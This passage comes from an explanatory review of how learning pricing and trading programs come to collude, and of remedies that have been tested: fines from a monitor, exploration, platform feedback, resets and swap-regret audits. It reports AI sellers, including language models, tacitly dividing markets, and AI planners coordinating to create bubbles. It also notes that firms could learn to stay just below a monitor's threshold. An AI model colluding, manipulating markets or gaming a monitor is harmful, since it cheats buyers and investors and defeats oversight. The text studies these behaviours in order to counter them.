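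The result is strong evidence that the written ban failed, but weaker evidence that fines restored competition, because the monitor watched the same two features that the score measures. A firm could therefore improve its score by learning what the monitor tolerates. Concentration in the fined runs averaged 18% above the Nash level. Given the costs and demand in the earlier experiment that this one copies, that is about 0.63 on the usual concentration index (the sum of squared market shares). The monitor withheld relief from fines when the index was above 0.65.

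The monitored firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it. No version of the experiment gave them the advice without the fines, so the advice may account for part of the effect. The fall in profits probably includes the fines themselves, and does not measure how much customers gained. One advantage is that the monitor responds to market outcomes, so it can operate without determining whether a firm is following a strategy or a habit.

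### More exploration, or a little economics

If sellers overprice because they stopped testing prices too soon, more testing should help. Asker and colleagues tried this with their memoryless sellers, which otherwise settle at a median price of about 8.4 in a market where competition would give at most 2.13. The sellers sometimes chose prices at random during the first 10,000 rounds, less often as time went on, and then continued without random choices until prices settled. With about ten random choices in the whole period, the median price was 8.03. It fell to 6.27 when sellers chose at random in 13% of the rounds, and to 4.15 when they did so in 44%. Even at 44%, a quarter of the runs ended above 6, and at least one ended at the monopoly price of 10.

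The economists call random pricing a limited success. At the highest rate tested, it removed about two thirds of the overcharge, but few firms would let a program set nearly half its prices at random. The random trials also stopped before the rival had settled, although they would have been most useful after that point.

A single fact from introductory economics worked much better. Asker and colleagues let the sellers know that demand never rises with price, but told them nothing about rivals' prices or the demand formula. A seller that charges p and sells x units can then infer two limits:

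- At any higher price it would have sold at most x units, so it lowers any estimate for that price that assumes more.
- At any lower price it would have sold at least x units, so it raises any estimate for that price that assumes less.

When a seller sells nothing at one price, it also lowers its estimates for every higher price, so high prices soon stop looking attractive. In 100 runs, the final prices lay between 2.03 and 3.84, whereas the lowest final price without this rule was 5.06. Learning was also at least ten times faster with the rule.

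This knowledge is better at preventing lock-in than at ending it. When two sellers are already stuck at a price of 8, each sells half a unit and earns 3. Each can infer that it would also sell at least half a unit at 7.9, but that guarantees a profit of only 2.95, less than the 3 they earn now, so neither makes the cut even though it would be profitable. A firm that adopted the rule would therefore have to retrain its program from the start.

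All these remedies had less effect on sellers that remember the last round's prices and value the future. The median prices below come from a market where the highest competitive price is about 2.51. Asynchronous sellers update their estimate only for the price they charged, while synchronous sellers update their estimates for every price.

| Change | Asynchronous | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 6.25 |
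| Random trials | 9.58 | 4.59 |
| A third seller | 9.17 | 3.34 |
| Knowing that demand slopes down | 7.50 | not needed |

Knowing the slope of demand lowers prices here more than adding a third competitor does. Prices still remain at three times the competitive level, because knowing the slope doesn't help a seller predict what happens after a price cut. None of these tests shows how much of the remaining overcharge comes from punishment.

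### More competitors

With memoryless sellers, adding just a few competitors lowered prices. Asker and colleagues report a median price of 2.84 with three sellers, 2.13 with four and 2.03 with five. Every two-seller run ended above the competitive level, compared with 12% of five-seller runs and 0.1% of ten-seller runs.

Five sellers that share the market at a price of 8 earn 1.2 each instead of 3. To get stuck there, they must all reach that price at the same time, and their estimates for all other prices must fall below 1.2 before they stop searching.

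Much of this success depends on the products being identical. When products differ, a seller can charge more than its rivals without losing every customer. Prices then ended above the Nash level in 67% of runs with five sellers and 61% with six.

Adding competitors is less effective against coordination sustained by well-enforced punishment. With identical goods, n sellers each get 1/n of the cartel's profit every period, while one that undercuts the others gets nearly all of it for one period. At a discount factor of 0.95, a grim trigger makes undercutting unprofitable for any n up to 20. Learning programs may have more trouble coordinating than this calculation assumes. In the calm trading market, where punishment keeps profits up, Dou and colleagues found that the profit index falls as traders join, at least from four traders on. The latest version of their paper reports a fall in the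 noisy market too, so there is no good reason to expect extra traders to do harm.

### What a platform can tell sellers, and what it can reward

Many learning programs trade on platforms whose operators know what would have happened if a participant had acted differently. Banchio and Mantegazza propose that the operators share some of this knowledge. In their example, a search engine auctions advertising space to two companies on three keywords, one for each company's brand and one neutral. Each company's program chooses which keywords to bid on and always bids what a click is really worth. The winner pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if nobody else bids, so bidding on all three keywords is best whatever the other company does.

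In 18 of 50 simulations, both programs still stopped bidding on the other's brand. Each company then earns an average of 0.60 a round instead of 0.30. The platform earns less because a lone bidder pays the minimum of 1.00 instead of the second-highest bid, which would have averaged 1.33.

The cause is the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in the prisoner's dilemma, where programs learn too slowly about actions they rarely take. The remedy is to tell each bidder after the auction what its other possible bids would have earned, so that its program can update all its estimates at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that for any auction in which honest bidding is always best, some feedback of this kind leads these programs to bid honestly. They also identify the message that reveals least about the other bidders. In an auction for two advertising slots, each bidder needs only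 two prices. Google's display auctions already report the minimum bid that would have won.

Revealing every bid would work too, but the economists warn that it could help bidders collude. Price competition has the same difficulty, because a seller needs to know what its rival charged. When two sellers offer identical goods, telling them anything less than the rival's price would not help. Hiding the last price stopped the traders in the calm market from punishing each other, but Asker and colleagues' better learners needed that price to work.

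Feedback also contains no information about the future, so it is a good remedy for programs that consider only current profit and a partial remedy for other programs.

Platforms can also reward sellers that cut their prices by giving them more exposure. In a computational study summarised by Asker and colleagues, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest find that such rules can limit collusion even among Q-learning sellers, benefiting both buyers and the platform.

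Such rules should help most where products differ, because undercutting gains a seller little there and extra buyers would make the gain easier to notice. They would not help a seller that never tries a lower price, since the stuck sellers in Asker and colleagues' study already ignore a price cut that would win them the whole market.

One round of extra exposure would be too little against a grim trigger. With a discount factor of 0.95, the price cut would have to earn about 1.84 in that round to be worthwhile, but two sellers in a cartel earn only 0.67 between them. The platform would have to keep favouring the seller in later rounds too.

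### Different programs and new partners

Errors do the most harm when competitors make the same ones, so an authority might want competitors to use different programs. In the pricing simulations, this worked when the difference gave one seller better information or put the sellers' timing out of sync.

Using a different brand of language model does not reliably do either. In *Institutional AI*, without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.22 on the collusion score and matched pairs averaged 2.98. The monitor reduced both scores by similar amounts. A diversity rule would therefore have to cover how programs learn, which an authority would find much harder to check than the supplier's name.

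The tests with unfamiliar partners showed that separating programs that learned together lowers prices sharply. An authority cannot swap software between competitors, but it could require firms to reset their programs at different times or to train them against many partners before use. Resets might work against both causes, because learned punishments and shared errors both depend on a common history.

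The effect of a reset would wear off as the programs learned again, and Calvano and colleagues' new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. For patient sellers in Asker and colleagues' market, a tenth of the training time would be about four and a half months if they set one price every 30 seconds. Resets every few months might keep prices down if programs in real markets learn as slowly as these do. Resets would also erase whatever the programs had learned about costs and demand.

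### Changing how programs learn

A direct remedy for over-pruning is to give each new result less weight. When Dou and colleagues lowered both traders' learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the noisy market came close to competition. Collusion also fell in the calm market, so correcting the bias did not strengthen punishment there. The lower rate requires longer training. Forgiving bad results, as lenient learners do in cooperative teams, could overcorrect in a noisy market, because it inflates the estimated value of the riskiest orders.

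Nisan and Zerah prove that learners they call domination-avoiding end up near the Nash price. An action is δ-dominated if a single alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of past rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε above zero, there is some δ such that, in the long run, it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, however its rivals behave.

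The 2020 market shows why this forces prices down when both sellers use such programs. Suppose the highest available price is 2.00.

1. Whatever the rival charges, up to 2.00, a price of about 1.69 earns more than any higher price. Both programs therefore give up prices above 1.69.
2. Against a rival that charges at most 1.69, a price of about 1.57 earns more than anything above it, so both programs give up that range too.
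3. The ceiling then falls to about 1.51, to 1.49 and on towards the Nash price of 1.473. A similar argument removes prices that are too low.

Nisan and Zerah prove that, in the long run, the sellers end up within two steps of the Nash price in almost every round, where a step is the largest gap between neighboring prices on the list. With the fifteen prices of the 2020 market, two steps is about 0.08. The theorem requires two sellers with equal costs and equally attractive products, and a price list that extends to both sides of the Nash price. It does not establish how many rounds this takes.

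Several standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights, which gradually raises the probability of actions that have done well; EXP3, which learns only from the actions it takes; and algorithms whose swap regret vanishes. A program can also take past prices into account and remain domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each combination of past prices.

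Domination avoidance works against both causes because programs with this property lack the foresight of a patient Q-learner. Such a program cannot keep neglecting a price that would nearly always have earned more, and the threat of later losses cannot hold it at a high price. This lack of foresight also gives firms a reason not to choose such a program, since two patient programs may earn more.

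#### Why ordinary regret is too weak a test

Low regret in the ordinary sense does not guarantee competition. Nisan and Zerah prove that in a market where customers always buy from one of two sellers, some programs whose regret vanishes reach arbitrarily high prices when they play each other. The Nash price in such a market would be 1.50 with the costs and price sensitivity of the 2020 market.

An example in Asker and colleagues' market, with a unit cost of 2, shows how this is possible. Suppose both sellers repeat the prices 4, 4, 6 and 10 in step with each other. They share the buyers every time and earn 1, 1, 2 and 4, an average of 2 a round. Ordinary regret compares this with the best single price:

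- Always charging 3.9 would win every round and earn 1.90.
- Always charging 5.9 would win two rounds in four and earn 1.95 on average.
- Always charging 9.9 would win one round in four and earn 1.975 on average.

No fixed price would have earned either seller more than the cycle did, so neither has any regret, although the average price is 6. Swap regret is positive, because a seller could have charged 9.9 in only the rounds when it charged 10, and earned 7.9 instead of 4. A program could follow this cycle while its regret stayed low, switch to a standard learner if its regret rose, and so have a valid guarantee of low regret against any rival. An authority that certifies pricing programs should therefore ask for low swap regret, as Hartline and colleagues' audits do.

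#### One good learner is not enough

The theorem by Nisan and Zerah also requires both sellers to learn well. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024), which Hartline discusses, shows in a model that prices can come close to the monopoly level when only one seller learns well. The other seller can bring this about against any algorithm with low regret, without ever reacting to anything.

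Suppose that seller draws its price at random, evenly between 2 and 10, in Asker and colleagues' market. The learner learns to charge 6, its best reply, which wins half the time and earns 2 a round. The random seller wins the other half at an average price of 4, and earns 1 a round. Buyers pay 5 on average, while two competitive sellers would charge 2.13 and earn almost nothing. If the random seller instead used a better-chosen mix of prices between about 5 and 10, buyers would pay about 7.9 on average and each seller would earn about 2.9 a round.

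The random seller gives up profit in individual rounds, but its reputation for charging high prices leads the learner to raise its own. Neither seller punishes the other or makes a mistake that loses it money overall, so banning retaliation or requiring the learner to learn better would not prevent this arrangement. An effective rule would have to cover the random seller too, for example by auditing every seller's swap regret.

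### When programs learn to plan

Fixing learning errors could also enable programs to coordinate in more demanding ways. The calm trading market illustrates this risk, since bad luck rarely misled the programs there and they learned to punish. More recent work gives trading programs an explicit planning module so that they anticipate how today's orders will change tomorrow's market.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A few informed traders can exploit them by buying together, letting the feedback investors push the price up further, and then selling together. The same scheme works in reverse with a falling price.

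Coordinating on a bubble is harder than sustaining an ordinary cartel. Once a large bubble has formed, each trader would rather abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a trader that deviates. When feedback trading was strong, the simulated planners still discovered the scheme without communicating and sustained it with combinations of price triggers. Goldstein reports that prices became more volatile and the market more fragile. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) likewise describes the result as coordination to manipulate the feedback investors.

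Over-pruning makes traders too cautious, so prices move too little, while the planners cause the opposite harm by trading too aggressively. This does not show that correcting over-pruning would lead traders to create bubbles, because the planners have new abilities and also trade in a different market, and nobody has tested these two differences separately. Pushing programs towards larger orders would help in the noisy market but could cause harm where many investors follow the trend, so a supervisor would need to know which market it faces before choosing a remedy.

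| Cause | Remedy | Evidence | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected prices | Tell sellers that demand slopes down | Asker and colleagues: final prices of 2.03 to 3.84, against a median of about 8.4 | Does not free sellers that are already stuck |
| Neglected prices | More random trials | Asker and colleagues: median of 4.15 with 44% random choices | Costly, and some runs stay at the monopoly price |
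| Unequal learning about actions | Feedback from the platform | Banchio and Mantegazza: proof for auctions where honest bidding is best | May reveal rivals' prices, and patient sellers still overprice |
| Over-pruning | Lower learning rate | Dou and colleagues: index of 0.2 instead of 0.7 | Longer training |
| Punishment through prices | Hide the last price from the programs | Dou and colleagues: index of zero in the calm market | Removes information that good learners need |
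| Learning error or punishment | More competitors | Asker and colleagues: median of 2.03 with five memoryless sellers, but 9.17 with three patient ones | Weaker when products differ |
| Learning error or punishment | Domination-avoiding programs | Nisan and Zerah: proof for two similar sellers | Both must use them, and patient programs may earn more |
| Market division by language models, cause unclear | Monitoring with fines | *Institutional AI*: severe collusion in 6% of runs instead of 50% | Firms may learn to stay just below the threshold |
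| Coordinated planning | None tested | Dou: simulated traders create and exploit bubbles | Encouraging bolder trading could make it worse |
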